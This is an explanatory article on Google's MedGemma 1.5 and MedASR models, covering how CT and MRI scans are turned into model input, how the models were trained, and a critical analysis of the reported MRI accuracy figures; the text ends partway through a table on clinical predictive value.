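# MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR: Google's open models for medical scans and dictation

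## What Google released, and the background needed to follow it

MedGemma 1.5 4B is a language model that accepts medical images together with text and answers in text. It has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by 2026 standards. MedASR is smaller, with 105 million parameters, and only transcribes doctors' dictation in English. Google built both models, and anyone who accepts its terms can download them.

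Google released MedGemma 1.5 on 13 January 2026. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) reported that the model classified disease findings in MRI scans with 65% accuracy on an internal test, up from 51% for the previous version. On an internal set of medical dictations, MedASR made 82% fewer word errors than Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's general-purpose speech recognition model.

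MedGemma 1.5 takes CT scans and whole pathology slides as well as MRI scans. It also compares a patient's chest X-rays over time, draws boxes around anatomical structures and extracts values from laboratory reports. Google offers it as a starting point that developers are expected to adapt and validate before use. Google's *MedGemma* overview page describes the model's image interpretation as not "yet clinical-grade".

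MedASR came out in December 2025, a month before MedGemma 1.5. Google's *Model documentation* for MedASR gives 18 December as the date of creation, Google's dated log of its health models lists the launch on 19 December, and Golden and Mahvar described the model in January as "recently released". The January announcement covered both models, which makes them easy to mistake for a joint release, as heise online's *AI Models for Medicine* does. The heise article also wrongly gives the 65% and 51% as CT results. The CT figures were 61% and 58%, a much smaller gain.

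### What CT and MRI measure, and why a volume is hard

A CT (computed tomography) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles while detectors on the far side record how much radiation gets through. A computer then works out the absorption at every point inside. The result is a three-dimensional grid of small blocks, or voxels, each with one number in Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

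Here μ is how strongly the tissue in that block absorbs X-rays. The formula puts water at 0 and air at about −1000. Fat falls a little below water, and dense bone can pass 1000. Since water and air set the scale, a given number means roughly the same thing on any scanner.

MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses instead of X-rays. The magnet lines up a small surplus of the hydrogen nuclei in the body, most of which are in water and fat. The pulses knock these nuclei out of line, and coils pick up the faint signal they give off as they settle back, which happens faster in some tissues than in others. An operator can make fluid look dark (a T1-weighted image) or bright (T2-weighted) by changing the timing of the pulses, so one examination usually yields several grids of the same body part. The numbers in these grids have no unit, and two machines can give quite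 different values for the same tissue. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats MRI values as purely relative and rescales each scan on its own.

A volume is a three-dimensional scan stored as a stack of two-dimensional images called slices. A chest CT with one slice per millimetre over 30 centimetres has 300 slices. At the common size of 512 by 512 points per slice, the scan contains nearly 79 million points, or voxels. A chest X-ray shows everything between the breastbone and the spine in one flat image. This hides things from a radiologist, but a model has only one image to process.

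The quantity of data matters more because the relevant part can be hard to find. A small bleed may show in only three or four slices out of 300. MedGemma 1, the 2025 predecessor, did not have to find those slices. It took CT and MRI only as single slices, and according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google's team added slices to the training data because a radiologist's report had identified them as showing something abnormal. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on whole examinations, with the findings section of the radiologist's report as the text to produce, so the task included locating the evidence for each finding.

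### How a language model takes in a picture

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. MedGemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

MedGemma handles images with a vision encoder, a separate network of 400 million parameters that converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a short series of vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors go into the same sequence as the words of the question, and the language model processes them like any other tokens. A model that combines text with images or other kinds of input is called multimodal. MedGemma's output is always text, so it writes out its answer even when Google tests it on classification. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren,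 Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that a dedicated classifier built directly on the encoder's vectors may well do better at such tasks.

According to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 85 slices take up 21,760 tokens, or 256 per slice. One X-ray also takes 256. The 300-slice chest CT would need 76,800 tokens, which would still fit, since the underlying language model can handle a sequence of about 128,000. But long sequences use a lot of memory during training, so Google kept each training example below 32,000 tokens and limited each query to 85 slices.

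The encoder also processes one flat image at a time, so a blood vessel that runs through forty slices reaches the language model as forty separate cross-sections. The language model then has to infer that they belong to one vessel, and more memory would not remove this problem.

### Four billion parameters, and what "open" covers

The 4B model's 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each, in the format (bfloat16) used by the sample code in Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. A single good graphics card can hold that and still have memory left for the input. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 1 takes up about 54 gigabytes at the same precision, which requires a card built for data centres. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, wrote that every model in the collection runs on one graphics processor and that developers can adapt the 4B version even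 to mobile hardware. The developer community litert-community has since published *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT*, a build that users can download and start from the command line. MedASR has about a fortieth as many parameters as the 4B model and fits on almost any device.

The obvious attraction for a hospital is that scans and recordings can stay in the building. Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026) give this in *MedASR* as a reason for keeping the speech model small. Golden and Pilgrim add that developers can fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own data for their own task, and that the downloaded file does not change. A company can alter an online model without much notice, but a hospital that has spent months testing one version of MedGemma can keep using that version.

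On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, the first 4B model scored 64%. The 27B text model scored 87.7% according to Golden and Pilgrim, and 86.2% according to a later report by Sellergren and colleagues. Sellergren and colleagues also found that the computing cost of the most expensive model in their comparison was 500 times that of MedGemma 4B. They acknowledge that a large commercial model may be better for someone who wants the best overall performance and doesn't need to run the model locally, keep it unchanged or save money.

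Writers on these models use "open" loosely. Wu and colleagues call MedASR open-source. The Decoder uses the same term for MedGemma, but notes that Google's terms impose restrictions beyond those of the standard Apache 2.0 software licence. Slator's *Google Launches MedASR, an Open Medical Speech-to-Text Model* uses "open-weight", which is more accurate. It means that the trained parameters (the weights) are available for download under whatever licence applies, whether or not the training data is public. Google has not released its main CT and MRI collections or the thousands of hours of dictation used to train MedASR. Outsiders can run the models, alter them and test them on their own scans or recordings, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch. They also cannot rerun the tests that produced the 65% and 82% figures, because both used internal Google data.

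### From Gemma 3 to MedGemma 1.5

Both models belong to Health AI Developer Foundations, a Google programme that has offered health models for download since 25 November 2024. Its early models were mostly encoders, which turn an X-ray or a skin photograph into numbers that developers can feed into their own classifiers. In October 2024, Google had already opened CT Foundation, an experimental online service that did the same for whole 3D CT volumes but could not answer questions about a scan in words.

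Gemma 3 is a family of general-purpose open-weight models that Google released in early 2025. MedGemma 1, announced that May, is Gemma 3 with further medical training. It launched as a 4B model that takes images and text and a 27B model that takes only text. In July, Google added a 27B version that also takes images and released the vision encoder separately as MedSigLIP. Golden and Pilgrim recommend MedSigLIP for sorting or retrieving images and MedGemma for tasks that need written output.

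Google trained the model in stages, starting with SigLIP, the image encoder in Gemma 3. SigLIP had learned from pairs of pictures and captions to give a picture and its matching text similar vectors. Google trained it further on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, but kept medical material to 2% of the mix so that it would still work well on ordinary pictures. Next, Google trained the language model to work with the updated encoder, with medical images making up about 10% of the material. The last two steps were distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards better answers.

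Of those 33 million pairs, about 32.6 million were small patches of pathology slides. CT and MRI slices together made up some 108,000, or about one pair in 300. Sellergren and colleagues report that the team adjusted the frequency of each dataset during training, so the raw counts are only a rough guide to what the encoder learned. MedGemma 1.5 uses the same encoder unchanged, so any improvement on scans came from the way Google prepares the slices and from further training of the language model.

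MedGemma 1 classified findings 15.5 to 18.1 percentage points better than plain Gemma 3 on chest X-ray datasets that weren't used to develop it. In the best-known result, a radiologist judged that 81% of its chest X-ray reports would lead to the same patient management as the original reports, or better. Golden and Pilgrim note that this study was unblinded, so the radiologist could know which report the model had written. The result was also weaker for abnormal X-rays, which matter most. In Sellergren and colleagues' evaluation, 49% of the generated reports for abnormal X-rays were rated equal to or better than the originals, compared with 68% for normal ones.

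The evidence for using MedGemma as a starting point comes from a different experiment. Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B on three datasets new to both models. MedGemma generally did better, and its lead was largest when the team used only a tenth of the available training data. Few hospitals have large labelled collections, so the result with limited data is probably the more useful one for the developers Google has in mind.

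The paper by Sellergren and colleagues appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 6 October 2026, almost nine months after MedGemma 1.5, but it evaluates MedGemma 1. It lists three-dimensional CT and MRI among the areas for future development, although Google had already released a model that accepts both. Two months later, Mohta and Golden (2026) announced a successor in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the new model builds on the newer Gemma 4.

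| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google announces MedGemma 1 |
| 9 July 2025 | MedSigLIP and the 27B model for images and text follow |
| 19 December 2025 | Google launches MedASR |
| 13 January 2026 | Google releases MedGemma 1.5 4B and presents MedASR again |
| April 2026 | Technical report on MedGemma 1.5 |
| May 2026 | Paper on MedASR |
| 6 October 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the paper on MedGemma 1 |
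| 3 December 2026 | Google releases MedGemma 2 |

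## How MedGemma 1.5 reads a CT or MRI scan

MedGemma's image encoder is unchanged and still takes one flat colour picture at a time. To handle CT and MRI, Google uses ordinary preprocessing code to turn each scan into a series of pictures before the encoder runs. It also trained the language model further on whole examinations, because the language model has to combine the encoder's results. The preprocessing code isn't part of the downloaded model, so developers have to run Google's version or write an equivalent. Pictures prepared in some other way won't match the ones in Google's training data.

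### From a volume to a sequence of pictures

An examination often contains several volumes. In CT, they may all come from one pass through the scanner, because the same raw measurements can produce a sharp version for bone and lung and a smoother one for soft tissue. In MRI, they are the different sequences, such as T1-weighted and T2-weighted images. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* requires a volume to have at least five axial slices (cut across the body at right angles to its length), all of the same thickness and with no more than 512 by 512 points each.

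Using only axial slices matters little for CT, where they are the norm, but more for MRI. Radiologists look for tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, mainly on slices that run lengthwise through the leg. Google's MRI collection includes knee examinations and its tests cover meniscal tears, but the model gets only the axial slices.

The code joins the accepted volumes end to end in one stack and enlarges each slice to the encoder's 896 by 896 pixels, which adds no detail. The encoder then divides each slice into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, computes a vector for each patch, and averages the vectors in four-by-four blocks. This leaves a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, which are the slice's 256 tokens.

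One token therefore covers 32 by 32 points of a full-size original slice. On a chest CT with points 0.7 mm apart, that is a square about 22 mm wide, and a nodule 5 mm across fills about 4% of it. The token's vector may still capture the nodule, because it contains more than a thousand numbers and can describe much more than the square's average shade. But the language model receives only this compressed description, not the original pixels.

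In its tests, Google labeled the tokens of each slice with the word "SLICE" and an index number. After the last slice came a question about whether one named condition was present in the volume. Google instructed the model to end its response with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no". For the internal test sets, Google also included the patient's history in the prompt, so the model had evidence beyond the scan.

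The language model has to connect the slices through attention, the mechanism by which it computes each token's meaning from the tokens before it. The same spot in the next slice is always 256 tokens plus a label further along, and a model can learn that offset from enough examples. In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used an encoder that processes the volume directly, and gave their language model the depth, height and width coordinates of every image token. They accept that image vectors can carry some geometry without these coordinates, so the difference between the two approaches is one of degree.

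The index also only counts slices. Google's prompts contain no distances in millimetres, and neighbouring slices may be 1 mm apart in one scan and 5 mm apart in another. If a model finds an enlarged aorta on ten consecutive slices, it cannot tell from the labels whether the enlargement is one centimetre long or five.

### What the limit of 85 slices costs

When a stack has more than 85 slices, the code keeps only 85, chosen at equal intervals. Those 85 slices leave about 10,000 of the 32,000 tokens in a training example for text, including the reason for the examination and the radiologist's findings.

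From a chest CT of 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, the code keeps 85, about 3.5 mm apart. A 2 mm finding that shows on two adjacent slices has a 57% chance (170 out of 300) of appearing on a slice the code keeps. With three adjacent slices, the chance rises to 85%. A finding that spans four slices will appear at least once, but often only once, which makes it harder to tell a small nodule from a blood vessel in cross-section. A 10 mm nodule appears on two or three of the kept slices.

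Extra volumes widen the gaps between selected slices. If the examination includes both a sharp and a smooth version of those 300 slices, the stack has 600, and the selected slices within each version are about 7 mm apart. Half of the selected slices then show the same anatomy a second time.

An MRI examination usually has fewer and thicker slices than a CT scan, but more sequences. Four sequences of 30 slices make a stack of 120, of which the code keeps 85, or about 21 of the 30 in each sequence. Since the code spaces its choices along the whole stack and not within each sequence, it doesn't always drop the same positions from each one. Radiologists often identify a lesion by comparing its brightness at one position across several sequences, for instance dark on T1-weighted and bright on T2-weighted images. For some positions, the model receives only one of the two images needed for that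 comparison.

A developer can reduce the damage by starting from thicker slices. Scanner software can average neighbouring 1 mm slices into 3 or 4 mm ones, and a chest CT then fits, or nearly fits, into 85 slices. A tiny finding would look fainter but wouldn't disappear.

The model's full input length has room for nearly 500 slices and a question, so the 85-slice limit is not built into the model. In *MedScribe*, Orlando, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma 1.5 sets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 slices from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs, and had it write a full report each time. A separate program then checked the reports for 18 conditions. The macro-F1 scores were 0.075, 0.090, 0.084 and 0.099, respectively. The model evidently runs with more than 85 slices, and it did best with 128, but its score was only 0.024 higher than with 16.

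Those scores are so low that missing slices cannot have been the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial Google model, scored 0.225 with 16 slices and 0.258 with 128. Word overlap between MedGemma's reports and the originals was lowest at 128 slices, so the longer input may have harmed the writing even though it slightly improved the findings. Orlando and colleagues point out that writing a whole report is a different task from answering the yes-or-no questions in Google's tests, and that lower scores should be expected.

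Instead of choosing equally spaced slices, the method in *XGLASS* (2026) ranks the slices of a chest CT by their likely relevance to the condition in question. In the evaluation, the first MedGemma 4B was given slices one at a time, and its F1 was higher on the top-ranked slices than on all 240, with the largest gains for small selections. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because it doesn't count findings on unselected slices as misses, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the selection contains more true cases. The idea still fits MedGemma 1.5 well, because a fixed number of slices is more useful when they come from the right part of the body.

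One can also avoid the budget by asking about each slice separately. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) did this with a slice every 5 mm, up to 48 per volume. For a yes-or-no question about a chest CT, it took the highest probability of "yes" on any slice as the answer for the whole volume. This required nearly 48 requests per scan, and no request could use evidence from a neighbouring slice, whereas MedGemma 1.5 receives the slices together.

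### Three CT windows in one colour picture

An ordinary picture has 256 brightness levels per colour channel. A CT scan has about 2,000 different values between air and dense bone. If one channel had to hold them all, each level would cover about 8 HU, and soft tissues that differ by 10 or 20 HU would look almost the same.

Radiologists have this problem with their monitors and solve it by windowing. They choose a range of HU values and spread it over the full brightness scale. Everything below the range turns black and everything above it turns white. For a window from *a* to *b*:

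level = 255 × (HU − *a*) / (*b* − *a*), cut off at 0 and 255

A narrow window brings out small differences but hides whatever lies outside it, so radiologists switch between windows as they read. *RadAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent for chest CT that has a tool for switching windows. The tool's presets include −1350 to 150 HU for lung, −450 to 1050 for bone, and −125 to 225 for the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

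MedGemma can't switch windows while it reads. Instead, Google uses the three colour channels of the picture to show three windows at once:

- Red covers −1024 to 1024 HU, from air-filled lung to dense bone.
- Green covers −135 to 215 HU and shows soft tissue, such as the abdominal organs.
- Blue covers only 0 to 80 HU and brings out faint differences in the brain, including fresh bleeding.

The formula gives these levels for some typical values:

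| Material | HU | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | −1000 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fat | −90 | 116 | 33 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 128 | 98 | 0 |
| Brain tissue | 35 | 132 | 124 | 112 |
| Fresh blood | 65 | 136 | 146 | 207 |
| Dense bone | 1000 | 252 | 255 | 255 |

Brain tissue and fresh blood differ by only 30 HU. In the red channel that is about 4 levels out of 255, which image noise could easily hide. The difference is 22 levels in green and 96 in blue (95 using the table's rounded values), and the blue difference is more than a third of the scale. On screen the brain would look grey and the bleed pale blue, a contrast that an encoder trained on colour pictures should detect easily.

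Other tissues appear in less detail. Healthy lung measures around −850 HU, far outside the green and blue windows, so only the red channel shows detail inside the lungs. Lung destroyed by emphysema measures about −950 HU. That 100 HU difference spans 12 levels in red, compared with 17 in the lung preset from *RadAgent*.

The technical report also mentions calcium deposits in blood vessels as a use for the blue channel. This works on a scan without contrast agent, because blood is near 40 HU and calcium is well above 80. In a CT angiogram, contrast agent can raise the blood in the arteries to 300 HU. Blood and calcium then both reach 255 in the green and blue channels, so only the red channel can distinguish them.

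Google assigned soft tissue to green because that channel contributes most to brightness in standard image processing. That weighting is based on human eyesight, so the encoder may not give green the same weight.

Using the colour channels in this way adds no tokens. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* sent each CT slice as two separate pictures, one with a lung window and one with a mediastinal window. With MedGemma's budget, two pictures per slice would allow 42 slices instead of 85.

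MedGemma 1.5 uses almost the same windows as MedGemma 1. According to *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma 1 had identical green and blue windows, and its red window ran from −1225 to 1025 HU. The new red window simply no longer assigns levels to values below that of air. Windowing can therefore explain very little of the difference between the two models on CT, and none of it on MRI.

### Why MRI needs a different method

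Fixed windows need a fixed scale, which MRI doesn't have. The same tissue can even have different values within a single image, because tissue close to a receiving coil gives a stronger signal than tissue further away.

Google's code therefore takes the scale from the scan itself by min-max normalisation. It finds the lowest and the highest value in the volume and stretches everything between them over the available range:

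level = 255 × (*v* − *v*_min) / (*v*_max − *v*_min)

An MRI slice goes into all three channels on the same scale, which produces a grey picture, whereas a CT slice reaches the encoder on three different scales.

The code computes the minimum and maximum once per volume, not per slice, so brightness is comparable across the slices of a sequence. If a region is brighter on slice 12 than on slice 11, the signal was stronger there. Brightness may not be comparable between patients, however. Healthy white matter might be at level 90 in one person's scan and 140 in another's, so the model has to rely on contrasts within the scan.

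The method's weakness is that a single voxel can set the scale for a whole volume, and a volume of 30 slices with 512 by 512 points has nearly 8 million voxels. Suppose all the tissue in a brain scan has values between 0 and 1000, and a lesion differs from its surroundings by 60. After normalisation, that difference is 15 levels. If a metal clip or fast-flowing blood produces one voxel with a value of 4000, all the tissue is squeezed into the lowest quarter of the scale, and the lesion's difference shrinks to 4 levels.

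A common remedy is to ignore the extremes when setting the scale. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* set the ends of the scale at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the non-zero voxels and clipped values beyond them to those limits. In the example, the stray voxel would turn white and the lesion would keep most of its contrast. Clipping removes the detail within the brightest half per cent of the non-zero voxels, which could matter if the finding of interest is very small and very bright. Developers who fine-tune MedGemma can make this change on their own data. The benefit is less clear with the unmodified model, because Google trained it on pictures made with min-max scaling.

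### How Google trained the model on scans

Google kept the encoder, MedSigLIP, frozen throughout, so training adjusted only the language model's parameters. A frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same image, so a team can compute the image tokens once and store them, as Google did to save memory when it trained MedGemma 1. But CT and MRI slices were only a tiny part of the encoder's medical training data, and if the encoder drops a subtle feature of a scan, training the language model can't recover it.

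The new scan data came from a network of US outpatient imaging centres. It has 282,963 CT examples of the head, chest and abdomen, and 167,674 MRI examples of the head, abdomen and knee. Each example has up to 85 slices, so the total could be as high as 38 million, compared with the about 108,000 CT and MRI slices Google had used to train the encoder.

Outpatients are well enough to come in for an appointment, so emergencies such as a fresh brain haemorrhage or acute appendicitis, both of which appear in Google's CT test, are probably rarer among them than in a hospital. A hospital that wants to use the model for emergency scans therefore has a particular reason to test it on its own patients.

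Google used both collections in three stages of training. The first was continued pretraining, in which the model does more next-token prediction, as in its original training, but on new material. For a scan, the model predicts the radiologist's findings one token at a time, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct next token. Google mixed in text and images from the original Gemma training, which is a usual precaution against a model losing its general abilities.

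The radiologist wrote each report after viewing the entire examination, including slices that slice sampling later discards and, in MRI, non-axial views. Some reports will therefore mention a small finding that none of the 85 slices shows, and training on them pushes the model to report findings that are not visible in its input. How often this happened is unknown, but it is one plausible source of invented findings.

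The second stage was distillation, in which MedGemma, the "student", learned from "teacher" models. Google used a large general-purpose teacher and added specialists, including models it had trained on the CT and MRI collections. A teacher provides more information than a report does. If the report reads "small left effusion", ordinary pretraining treats "left" as the only correct answer after "small". A teacher might give "left" a probability of 70% and "right" 20%, so the student also learns how uncertain the answer is.

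A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts these scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, storing them all for every position in every report would take an enormous amount of space. Google sampled 256 per position, about one in a thousand. Likely tokens had a greater chance of selection, so the sample should contain most of the words that could sensibly come next. The student learns by minimising the cross-entropy over this sample:

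loss = −Σ *p*_teacher(*i*) × log *p*_student(*i*)

Here *i* runs over the sampled tokens. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student also copies the teacher's mistakes. A specialist trained on the same reports will have picked up their omissions.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, which needs a rule for scoring the model's answers. For pathology slides, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the original report. The technical report lists CT and MRI among the data for this stage but doesn't give their scoring rule. The rule matters because scoring by wording teaches a model to sound like a radiologist, while checking for a correct yes or no would prepare it directly for the kind of question in Google's tests.

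Google describes the second and third stages as the Gemma 3 recipes with medical data added. The technical report gives results only for the finished model, so readers can't tell how much each stage contributed to the better scores on scans, or how much of the gain came from showing the model whole volumes for the first time.

### What a developer sends and gets back

According to Google's model card, MedGemma 1.5 takes text and images as input and produces up to 8,192 tokens of text. The card's sample code uses about a dozen lines to send the model a chest X-ray and ask for a description. CT and MRI scans need preprocessing before the model can read them.

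Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, usually with one file per slice. For a CT scan, the developer has to put the files in order, convert the stored values to Hounsfield units, select the slices, apply the three windows and insert the labels before adding a question. Golden and Mahvar point to tutorial notebooks with working code for CT and for pathology slides. They mention none for MRI, so developers may have to write the MRI normalisation themselves from the description in the technical report.

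Mistakes in preparing the images are easy to overlook because the model accepts any picture of the right size. If a developer sends grey CT slices with a single window, it will still return a fluent answer. The only sign of the mistake may be a lower score on a test set with known diagnoses.

Google also sells a service that does the preprocessing. The model card describes options for running MedGemma on Google's servers that prepare CT and MRI scans directly from online storage, and Google Cloud advertises a "DICOM-aware" version of the model for this purpose. This saves a good deal of programming but requires sending the scans off-site.

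MedGemma 1.5 answers in sentences, which may describe the findings or give a short argument ending in yes or no, depending on the question. It doesn't mark findings on the slices or give a probability for its answer. Developers who run the model themselves can calculate one from the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", but answers with a calculated probability of 80% won't necessarily be right 80% of the time. According to the model card, MedGemma may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than Gemma 3, and Google has neither evaluated nor optimised it for conversations of several turns. Users can still ask a follow-up question such as "which slice shows this best?", but the model's performance on such questions is untested.

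Asking about one condition at a time takes a lot of computation when the list is long. To check a scan for the 18 conditions in CT-RATE, Google had to query the model 18 times. Each query included 85 slices, for a total of about 392,000 image tokens per patient. Google tested only a few models on this dataset because of the long running time, according to the technical report. Developers can avoid much of the repetition because the images come before the question in the prompt. Software that saves its intermediate results can process the images once and then add each question in turn.

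Google expects developers to fine-tune the model for better accuracy on a particular task. Google's *MedGemma* overview page describes two options: training only the language model, so that it makes better use of the existing image tokens, or training the encoder as well. Training only the language model takes less compute and lets a team reuse stored tokens. Training both needs more memory, particularly with 85 images per example, but only this option can train the encoder to detect details of CT and MRI scans that it now misses.

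## The MRI test: from 51% to 65%

Google measured the effect of the new MRI training by asking yes-or-no questions about whole examinations. MedGemma 1.5 answered 64.7% of them correctly, and MedGemma 1 answered 51.3%. The test contains equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so a model that guesses, or answers yes every time, scores 50%. MedGemma 1 was therefore at about chance level, and MedGemma 1.5 is about 15 points above chance.

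### How Google built the test

The scans came from the same network of US outpatient imaging centres as the training data, though Google kept the test examinations out of training. The questions cover seven conditions:

- Brain: acute infarct (tissue that has recently lost its blood supply), haemorrhage and multiple sclerosis
- Knee: meniscal tears and fractures
- Abdomen: liver disease and pancreatic lesions

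Google took the correct answers from the radiologists' original reports and did not have anyone read the scans again. According to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, a pattern-matching program searched the reports for wording that suggested a condition was present, and a Gemini model then extracted a label from the text. A radiologist checked a random subset of the labels. That radiologist specialised in the heart and chest, which the MRI questions don't cover, but recognising that a report mentions a torn meniscus takes little knowledge of knees. It matters more that Google hasn't published how many labels the radiologist checked or how many were wrong.

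If a report didn't mention a condition, Google counted it as absent. This is reasonable for an acute infarct, which a radiologist is unlikely to leave out, but riskier for minor findings. A radiologist looking for a pancreatic lesion may not mention a slightly fatty liver, and a model that correctly answers yes to "liver disease" is then marked wrong. Because of such errors, even a model that read every scan correctly would score below 100%.

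Google then dropped surplus cases until each condition had as many positives as negatives. The published figure is the average of the accuracies for the seven conditions, so a condition with few cases counts as much as one with many.

### The scores against chance level

Google gave the same test to seven other models, including its large commercial Gemini models and Qwen3 VL 4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

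| Model | Accuracy (%) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.7 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 10.3 |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 57.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.5 | 5.5 |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 49.6 | −0.4 |

A model that answered 29% of the questions correctly and chose the rest of its answers by coin flip would score about the same as MedGemma 1.5. For MedGemma 1 4B, that share is under 3%.

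MedGemma 1.5, a 4B model, beat both Gemini models under conditions that favoured it. Only MedGemma 1.5 had trained on whole MRI examinations from this network. Google's team had also adjusted the prompts by hand until they worked well for MedGemma 1.5, and it reports that changes to prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores. The team ran the MedGemma models at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token, and the other models at their default temperature, which adds some randomness. Each model answered each question once, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between runs.

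Gemini 3 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro by almost five points, so the test evidently measures more than general ability. The gap may arise because the two models differ in how readily they answer yes when unsure.

MedGemma 1 27B scored 6 points higher than the 4B version without any training on whole MRI volumes. Size alone can't explain this, because plain Gemma 3 27B stayed at chance. The larger medical model may have been better at recognising disease on the slices, or may have made better use of the text that came with them.

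Google has published three figures for the improvement from MedGemma 1 to 1.5. Golden and Mahvar give 14 points, the difference between the rounded scores of 65% and 51%. The results table in the technical report gives 64.7% and 51.3%, a difference of 13.4 points. The report's abstract gives 11 points, with no explanation. The abstract's CT figure matches the table, so the 11 may be left over from an earlier run or a mistake. The best figure is 13.4, because it comes from the more precise scores.

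### The scan or the patient's history?

Including the patient's history in the prompts is realistic, since radiologists get it too, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If the history reads "known multiple sclerosis, follow-up", a model can answer the question about multiple sclerosis without using the scan. A history of a twisted knee that keeps locking would similarly point to a meniscal tear.

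The usual way to check how much a model relies on the images is to repeat the test without them, but Google doesn't report a result for this. If MedGemma 1.5 scored 60% on the history alone, the scan would be adding less than 5 points, while a score of 50% would mean that nearly the whole gain depends on the images.

Some of the 13.4 points may come from MedGemma 1.5's use of the history rather than better reading of the scans, and the published results can't separate the two. Unlike the other models, MedGemma 1.5 was trained on examples that paired the reason for each examination with the radiologist's findings. It could therefore learn which findings usually follow which complaints at these centres, even when it couldn't detect the finding on the slices. Every model in the comparison received the history, and four of the eight stayed within 1.5 points of chance, so the histories can't be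 revealing enough for every model to answer from them.

Other research suggests that the concern is realistic. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which leading models kept 70 to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions after researchers removed the images. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which MedGemma 27B received prompts that mentioned an MRI scan but contained no imaging data. On one dataset, the mention alone raised the model's F1 from 0.467 to 0.582. F1 combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and it can go up just because a model answers yes more often. The result shows that the model's answers can change without any new evidence, but not that it became better at diagnosis. On another dataset, MedGemma 4B reached an F1 of 0.739 from text alone.

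The training and test scans also came from the same network of imaging centres, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do elsewhere. MRI brightness varies between machines, and a model could adapt to one network's scanners and settings and do worse at a hospital with different ones. For CT, Google added a test on a public collection that it hadn't used in development, but it published no equivalent for MRI.

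### Figures that Google did not publish

There are no results for the seven separate conditions. The model could average 64.7% by scoring about 65% on each of them, or by scoring 60% on six and 93% on the seventh. In the second case, it would be quite useful for one condition and poor for the rest. A developer building a tool for knee injuries can't tell from the average whether MedGemma 1.5 is a good place to start.

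Google also doesn't report sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition for whom the model answers yes, or specificity, the share of patients without it for whom the model answers no. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the two, so a model with 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity scores 65%, as does one with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first finds most cases but raises false alarms for 60% of patients without the condition, while the second misses 60% of cases.

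The size of the MRI test is unknown as well. The technical report has a table of its new test sets, which lists 1,229 examples for the internal CT test, but the table has no row for MRI. Without the number of questions, nobody outside Google can calculate a confidence interval, and Google doesn't give one. A rough estimate of the margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

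Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. The margin of error around 64.7% would be about 2.7 points either way with 1,200 questions and about 5.4 points with 300. In both cases, the 13.4-point improvement over MedGemma 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance with 300 questions, and would be only just large enough to make that unlikely with 1,200.

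### What 65% could mean in a clinic

In Google's test, half of the cases for each condition are positive. Most conditions are much rarer among patients who are scanned, so a positive answer from the model is less likely to be correct for them than in the test.

Assume, purely for illustration, that the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 65% and that 5% of patients have the condition. Out of 10,000 patients, 500 have it. The model answers yes for 325 of them and misses 175. Of the 9,500 patients without the condition, it wrongly answers yes for 35%, or 3,325. That makes 3,650 yes answers, of which 325 are right, or about 9%. In general:

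share of yes answers that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. The next table keeps it at 5% and compares three models that would all score 65% on a balanced test.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found (of 500) | False alarms | Yes answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
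| 65% | 65% | 325 | 3,325 | 8.9% |
| 90% | 40% | 450 | 5,700 | 7.3% |
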